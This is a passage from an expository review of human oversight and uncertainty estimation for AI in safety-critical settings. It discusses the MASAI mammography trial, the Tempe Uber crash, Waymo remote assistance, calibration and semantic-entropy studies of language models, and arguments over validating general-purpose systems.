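The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It did so, with a plausible range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

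The higher sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of cancers that would never have made the patient ill. Sensitivity is calculated only from known cancers, so it rises when screening finds more of them. This is less of a concern here because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began.

MASAI supports using AI to decide where radiologists spend their time. It did not test whether the network could read mammograms alone when it was confident, because at least one radiologist read every one. Its AI score also measured cancer risk, not the software's uncertainty.

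CoDoC, a deferral system that Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, comes closer to such a test. It learns from past cases when to accept the AI's answer and when to use the clinic's normal process. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites it as evidence that selective deferral can improve accuracy and reduce workload. On British mammography records, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. Because the test used old records, it could not show how radiologists would behave if the system chose their cases.

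*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9% and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists.

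That is a large gain, but it may have little to do with uncertainty about individual scans. A version given only which of 14 conditions was in question, without the scan or the AI's answer, also reached about 97.5%. The system had apparently learned which reader was best for each condition, which a hospital could list in a short table. Sun and colleagues also pooled several radiologists' answers into one, so the result may not hold for a single radiologist on duty.

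### What people do with the AI's answer

People who review an AI's answer may follow it even when it is wrong, an error called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time.

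MASAI's good average results are compatible with this. If the software is usually right, following it helps on most scans and does harm mainly on the few it gets wrong, where the patient most needs an independent reader.

Experiments give limited support to the idea that showing people an AI's uncertainty helps them correct its errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Showing the AI's confidence made people rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The participants had little knowledge they could use to correct the AI's doubtful answers, so the result may not apply to specialists.

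Radiologists have such knowledge, but they also had difficulty using an AI's probabilities. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists these probabilities did not consistently improve diagnosis. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated its opinion as independent of theirs although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

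Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from some of the same researchers. Both results suggest that hospitals should not show the AI's output on every scan, but they differ on how often the output helps. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning scans to the different arrangements and following patients until the correct diagnosis is known.

### Seconds: the Tempe crash

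On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

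| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

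Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. This operator had been streaming a video on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving. The crash is therefore weak evidence that alert people react too slowly, but much stronger evidence that people do not stay alert.

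Supporters of uncertainty estimates can also point to the changing classifications, a sign of doubt that the software did not use. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. An alert at first detection might just have been enough, but sounding one for every unidentified object would produce many false alarms.

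The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring automation and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so a supervisor can catch a smaller share of a network's errors as the network improves. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its supervisor catches 95% of them, so that one gets through every 200 hours. If the network improves to one error every 100 hours but the supervisor catches half, one still gets through every 200 hours.

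The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The operator's distraction was a serious failure, but Uber's design relied on a kind of attention that research had already shown to be unreliable.

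Experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control after the car signals them to. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, without an emergency. Allowed to take over at their own pace, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. A system designed for the average driver would leave slower ones without enough time, and even a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

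### Minutes: remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car can request help from a person in an office. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo stated that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, such as for a way around an obstacle, and on average receives an answer within "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and it can reject the advice. Waymo does not rely on these assistants to avoid collisions.

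This design avoids the main problem in Tempe, because the assistant has a specific question to answer and the car can often stop and wait. The answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked the assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the human intervention made the car less safe.

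*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also suggests that a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence might have contributed. The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish that either factor did, and it places the assistant in Michigan.

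Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some first sent requests for remote confirmation. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that these requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. More than 1,500 cars stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

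If each answer takes 15 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 280 requests a minute. That is enough when requests arrive separately, but if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last will wait more than five minutes. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how close the companies are to such a limit. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. The number would still help outsiders judge whether enough assistants are available in an emergency.

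### Conditions for a useful intervention

The three designs give people different amounts of time and different powers.

| Design | Time available | What the person receives | What the person can do | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in a test car | 2 to 4 seconds in Tempe | A view of the road and a late alert | Take full control | Stopped watching |
| Remote assistance | Seconds, or minutes if the car can wait safely | A question and camera images | Give advice, which the car may reject | Gave a wrong answer, or could not keep up |
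| Reading scans | Usually hours or longer | The scan and sometimes the AI's output | Make the diagnosis | Followed wrong suggestions |

Giving people more time to intervene helps only if the system stays safe in the meantime. A scan can wait for a second radiologist, and a car stopped somewhere safe can wait for a person to intervene. When a car is approaching a pedestrian at speed, it cannot safely wait for the driver, so automatic braking has to be the main safeguard and the driver an extra one.

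The person also needs information that does not just repeat the network's mistake. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which keeps that opinion partly independent but takes longer. A remote assistant could see several seconds of video and a warning that the car has detected a possible school bus, instead of having to give one quick answer.

Anyone supervising a car should be able to stop it, but overruling its caution should require more evidence. In Austin, for example, Waymo could have required two assistants to agree before the car passed a possible school bus. This would take longer and need more staff, but a short delay is worth accepting to avoid injuring a child.

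There have to be enough staff for the worst plausible hour, not just the average one. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it reduced the workload by putting two operators in each car and limiting driving shifts to four hours. It also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. These measures address the failures in Tempe, but two employees per car would defeat the purpose of a commercial driverless service.

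Practice is the hardest condition to maintain because a good network makes few errors for people to correct. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment responded faster. Waymo's assistants train on recordings of real events and must requalify every six months. Airports go further by inserting images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. Hospitals and robotaxi companies could plant errors too, as long as a second system stops them from affecting a patient or a moving car. If reviewers then caught 240 of 300 planted errors, the developer should assume in its safety case that people catch about 80% of such errors, and fewer if the real ones are harder to spot.

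## Measuring uncertainty in language models

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if engineers can identify those cases. An image classifier gives a score to each of a few possible answers, and engineers can calibrate those scores against results. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for each possible next token, but none of these is the probability that the finished answer is true.

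The earlier methods also need a list of possible answers to compute an entropy or build a prediction set. Free text has no such list, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a method that compares wordings counts them as two different answers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

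The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, even if both state the same fact. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, but this correction has little theoretical basis. A common misconception can also have a high probability because people often write it.

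Token probabilities work better on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the model behaves like a classifier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. For free text, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and highest token entropy in an answer into one score. On eight question sets and ten models, this score detected errors about as well as methods that need many sampled answers.

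The simplest alternative is to ask the model for its confidence in words or as a percentage. This needs no access to the model's internals, and a doctor can read the result. However, *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the stated confidence depends on how the question is phrased, and that training on human preferences can inflate it further.

A language model's stated confidence can help predict its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models answered 1,000 factual questions, then received the same questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often where their confidence had been low. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.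 In one model, the researchers also changed the internal activations associated with confidence. Raising confidence made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the answers' meanings instead of their wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general way to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

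The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model judges this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability of each meaning is its share of the samples. Suppose that seven of ten answers mean G12C, two mean G12D and one names another protein. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats instead of bits, the semantic entropy is

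$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

If ten answers are all worded differently, the entropy of the wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the answers all mean the same thing. In that case, the semantic entropy is zero.

Now suppose the model gives the wrong answer, G12D, all ten times. There is one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the semantic entropy is zero. A correct answer repeated ten times would get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such consistent errors, which a model can learn from mistakes in its training text.

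Ten samples are also too few to find rare errors. Even if all ten answers match, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often the model would give a different answer is about a quarter.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics, using open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the chance that each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

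| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

The advantage is clear, but a score of 0.79 means the method ranks about one in five such pairs wrongly. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better in larger models, so the gap may be smaller today.

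Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement. When a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Long texts need more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions.

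### Probes and filters

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces this computation with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a probe to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, so it needs only one run of the model.

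Kumaran and colleagues found that activations contain information about confidence that is missing from both token probabilities and stated confidence, which is a good argument for probes. The main argument against probes is that they can do worse under distribution shift, as the trained classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison did when its training and test questions came from different sources.

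Conformal filtering, proposed by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto in 2024, removes doubtful claims from an answer instead of rejecting the whole answer. Suppose developers collect 99 answers to medical questions, split them into claims and have doctors mark each claim true or false. Any of the methods above can give each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the developers record the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. They use the 90th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. A program then checks each claim in a new answer and deletes those that score at or below the threshold.

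If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, the filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. As with ordinary conformal prediction, this is an average, so false claims can still usually survive in a particular specialty. If the model is as confident in false claims as in true ones, the filter has to delete nearly everything. Deletion can also make an answer more dangerous. For example, a filter might keep a correct dose but remove a true warning for patients with kidney disease because the model was less confident in the warning.

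### Results in medicine

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Correct answers | Average calibration error |
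|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average error of 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of the error is due to chance. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 0.02 if all its answers fell into one bin, and more if they fell into several.

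A model that is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.10 because it is too cautious. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken to suggest that an error of this size means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong.

A low calibration error on an examination may also be a poor predictor of calibration on harder questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 0.50. The other nine had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

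Language models also express high confidence in wrong answers on some medical tasks. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether models could detect blocked heart arteries from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.40 and ChatGPT's was 0.23, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models that explained radiology reports to patients expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors.

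No company's models are consistently the best calibrated. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a calibration error of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3 on diagnoses of blistering diseases of the mouth, although the two models' Brier scores were about the same. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated. A hospital therefore has to measure the calibration of its chosen model and version on the intended task.

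### Whether models abstain when they should

Calibrated confidence helps a patient only if the system withholds doubtful answers. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 questions from the same medical collection. When they added warnings that clinical details might be missing, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence stayed slightly below its accuracy. This is reasonable, since the warnings removed no information. In a harder experiment, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Some models chose that option far more often than others, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

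Language models can differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with questions about microbes that do not exist and told them they could answer "NA". The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A program that always answered "NA" would score better than GPT-5-nano, so a fair test must also include real microbes.

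Wang and colleagues examined whether models become more cautious when errors cost more. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost λ points. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Wang and colleagues then used a separate rule to apply the formula to each model's stated confidence. This raised every model's score on the hard questions, but all ten scores stayed below zero, the score of a program that never answers. A separate rule thus works better than an instruction to be careful, but it cannot make up for badly calibrated confidence.

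Training can make a language model's stated confidence more reliable. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to state calibrated confidence on questions about medical images. When these models abstained below a fixed confidence level, they made fewer wrong recommendations than models trained in other ways.

### Whether training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that language models make things up because of how developers train and test them. The first part of their argument concerns the initial training on text. A model trained to match the frequencies in its text learns that sentences about birthdays contain dates. If a person's birthday is missing from the text, the model still produces a date, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly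 the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The second part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They recommend that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer.

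On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating the penalty would change which systems look best. They added a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed. The table gives the average score per question with and without this safeguard.

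| Model | Accuracy only, scoring not stated | One-point penalty, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 without, 0.61 with | 0.46 without, 0.55 with |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 without, 0.42 with | 0.18 without, 0.30 with |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 without, 0.36 with | 0.22 without, 0.26 with |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 without, 0.34 with | 0.14 without, 0.17 with |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is strong evidence that ordinary scoring discourages caution. No model in the experiment was trained under the new scoring rules, so the results don't show whether those rules would produce more truthful models.

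One objection is that human raters also create this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to provide them. Changing the published tests would not remove this incentive. A more radical objection rests on a proof, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes to Xu and colleagues, that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise respond "I don't know". Such a system would avoid false answers but lose most of what makes a language model useful.

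It is also unclear how much stated penalties change models' behaviour. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, whereas the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly did. The studies used different models and questions, which may explain the difference. In both studies, the change was too small. With penalties of three or nine points per error, all four models in the 2026 experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

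### Errors over many steps

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching records, running code and sending orders. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The success rate depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. When each step of a 100-step run is right 99% of the time, anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs can succeed. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, none succeed.

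The calculation can be too pessimistic because agents can correct mistakes. A programming agent that runs its code may see a test fail and try again. If it repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster in a few hard tasks, so more of the other tasks finish without any.

If a language model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. This estimate can be too optimistic if engineers measure the 99% on short tests with correct inputs, because in a long task the model works from its own earlier output. If reliability falls to 97% per step in the second half, the success rate drops to 13%. One mistake can also cause others. Suppose a task can survive one error but not two. At 99% reliability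 per step, it would succeed 74% of the time with independent errors, but only 37% of the time if the first error always leads to a second.

Errors that build on one another are also hard to detect. If an agent records the wrong drug allergy at step 3 and an engineer samples ten versions of step 40, all ten may rely on the same false record and agree, so semantic entropy would be zero. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines this kind of failure in detectors that use only the model's own output. A check against the original patient record could reveal the error, because that record does not depend on what the agent wrote earlier.

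Engineers can avoid assuming that steps fail independently by adding up the error rates, as for a series of prediction sets. If each of 100 steps fails at most once in 2,000 runs, at least 95% of runs succeed. Few language models are nearly that reliable on open questions. Engineers can instead treat the whole task as one case, as Cherenson and Panagou did with robot missions. As with distribution shifts, 59 passes in a row on representative tasks would show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 95%, and engineers would not need to know how reliable each step is.

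## Whether a general-purpose system can be validated for safety-critical use

Passing 59 representative tasks is good evidence only if someone knows which tasks are representative. For the pedestrian detector, engineers can find out by recording what a fleet of cars encounters. A general-purpose system such as a chatbot attempts whatever its users ask, so representative tasks are harder to identify. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can validate such a system for safety-critical use. Others reply that a developer can restrict it to one task and test the restricted system like any other product.

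### Why generality makes testing harder

A general-purpose system is not harder to validate merely because it has more possible inputs. If a system passes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This holds however many inputs are possible, because the chance that a random test reveals a failure depends only on how often failures occur in use. Similarly, a poll of 3,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

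A large range of possible inputs does not by itself make a system impractical to test, since camera-based detectors also have one and can be tested. Regulators nevertheless sometimes attribute the difficulty of validating general-purpose systems to size. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warned that for devices whose AI produces text, images or other content, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

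However, the 3,000 tests have to follow the operational profile, and a general-purpose system has no stable one. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise referral letters, and one summary in 2,000 contains a dangerous error. Staff then start asking it about drug doses. These questions soon make up 5% of its use, and it gets one in 50 of them dangerously wrong. The overall failure rate rises from 0.5 to about 1.5 per 1,000 although the model has not changed, and no amount of testing on letters could have predicted the increase.

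Engineers could try to prove a limit on the failure rate that holds for any mix of uses. The overall rate is an average over all situations, so it cannot exceed the rate in the worst one. They would therefore have to test every situation separately. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the patient is a child, is pregnant or takes blood thinners, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The table shows how many failure-free tests they would need for a limit of one failure in 1,000.

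| Yes-or-no conditions | Combinations | Tests for 95% confidence in each combination | Tests for 95% confidence in all of them at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 million | 10 million |
| 20 | About 1 million | 3 billion | 18 billion |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 3 trillion | 26 trillion |

The last column is higher because some combinations will pass by luck. If all 1,024 combinations had a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per use, about 51 would still pass 3,000 tests each without a failure.

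The same arithmetic applies to narrow systems, but engineers usually know more about which conditions interact. If failures came only from pairs of conditions, such as darkness and rain, far fewer tests would be enough. A test with 30 conditions covers 435 pairs at once. If engineers choose the setting of each condition at random, each combination of settings for a pair appears in a quarter of the tests, so about 12,000 tests would cover every combination 3,000 times. However, nobody has a good reason to assume that a language model's failures come only from pairs of conditions.

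Even a representative sample is useless if nobody can tell which outputs are failures. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to show how narrow and open-ended tasks differ in this respect. Developers of a narrow system settle what counts as correct when they define its task. An open-ended summary has no such standard, because it can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. For example, a hospital summary might list a patient's drugs correctly but omit that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week.

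Two doctors may disagree about whether that omission is a dangerous error. If they disagree about 1% of summaries, 3,000 tests will produce about 30 disputed cases. The tests would support a limit of one failure in 1,000 only if all 30 turned out to be harmless.

Language models can also be sensitive to how a prompt is written. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and the accuracy of one small open model differed by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old, and current ones may well be less fragile, but a tester who phrases every question the same way still tests only one wording. Testers can reduce this problem by taking questions from real users.

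Finally, the supplier may change the model. In March 2023 and again in June, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Unlike a car company that retrains its own detector, a manufacturer that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect such updates.

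### From prohibition to one assessment for each use

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Like Aravantinos and Schlicht, Dobbe treats safety as a property of the whole system, which for Dobbe includes people and procedures. On this view, a component's reliability does not determine whether its use is safe. An accurate face-recognition system is unsafe when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots receive updates and train for sudden changes.

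Dobbe objects to generality because of what Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software is not limited by the strength of materials, as steel structures are, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

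Much of this applies equally to narrow systems. The weather example supports Dobbe's opponents, because it suggests that engineers could build a safe system around an unreliable language model. The curse of flexibility is a better argument against general-purpose systems, but it is weaker if a developer removes most of the functions before release.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings argues for keeping generative AI out of weapons and all other safety-critical systems until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, meaning produce false content. The argument depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much the system's outputs vary, both of which are extreme for generative AI in a weapon. Cummings rejects human supervision as a remedy because frequent false information overwhelms people who have little time to decide.

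In US crash reports for self-driving cars, Cummings found about twice as many crashes caused by false detections as by missed objects. Typically, the car brakes hard for something that is not there and another vehicle hits it from behind. Nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Cummings cites a finding that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts, but that model is several generations old. The claim that all self-driving cars need direct human oversight does not fit Waymo's statement that it has about 70 assistants for more than 3,000 cars. Variable outputs are also less of a problem than they may seem, because a developer can remove most of the variation by making the model always choose its most probable next token. However, this does not make the model safer if it consistently gives the wrong dose.

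A measured failure rate can be enough for validation, provided the tests represent real use. Regulators do not require manufacturers of other products to predict individual failures. The FDA's draft limit for injectors, for example, is a failure rate, even though nobody can tell which injector will fail. Predicting hallucinations would still help. Cummings suggests that if engineers knew that shadows in tunnels caused false detections, they could make the headlights brighter there.

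Cummings acknowledges the counterargument that such systems cannot mature without real-world exposure, and calls for test ranges that provide it safely. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) recommends strict testing and governance instead of outright bans for AI weapons in general, but judges generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, agrees that nobody can assess the risk of a general model for every possible use, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. Developers would define an operational design domain for each use, describing the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups at particular risk and the assets to protect. Assessors would then look for hazards within that domain. One of Khlaaf's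 examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because too few of its training images showed such cancers.

Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and no assessment covers vehicles in general. The comparison is persuasive, but the method identifies hazards without showing how to measure their likelihood, which Khlaaf treats as an open problem. It also lacks a threshold for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that society has long-established risk thresholds for nuclear and other safety-critical systems, while governments have not agreed on any for AI.

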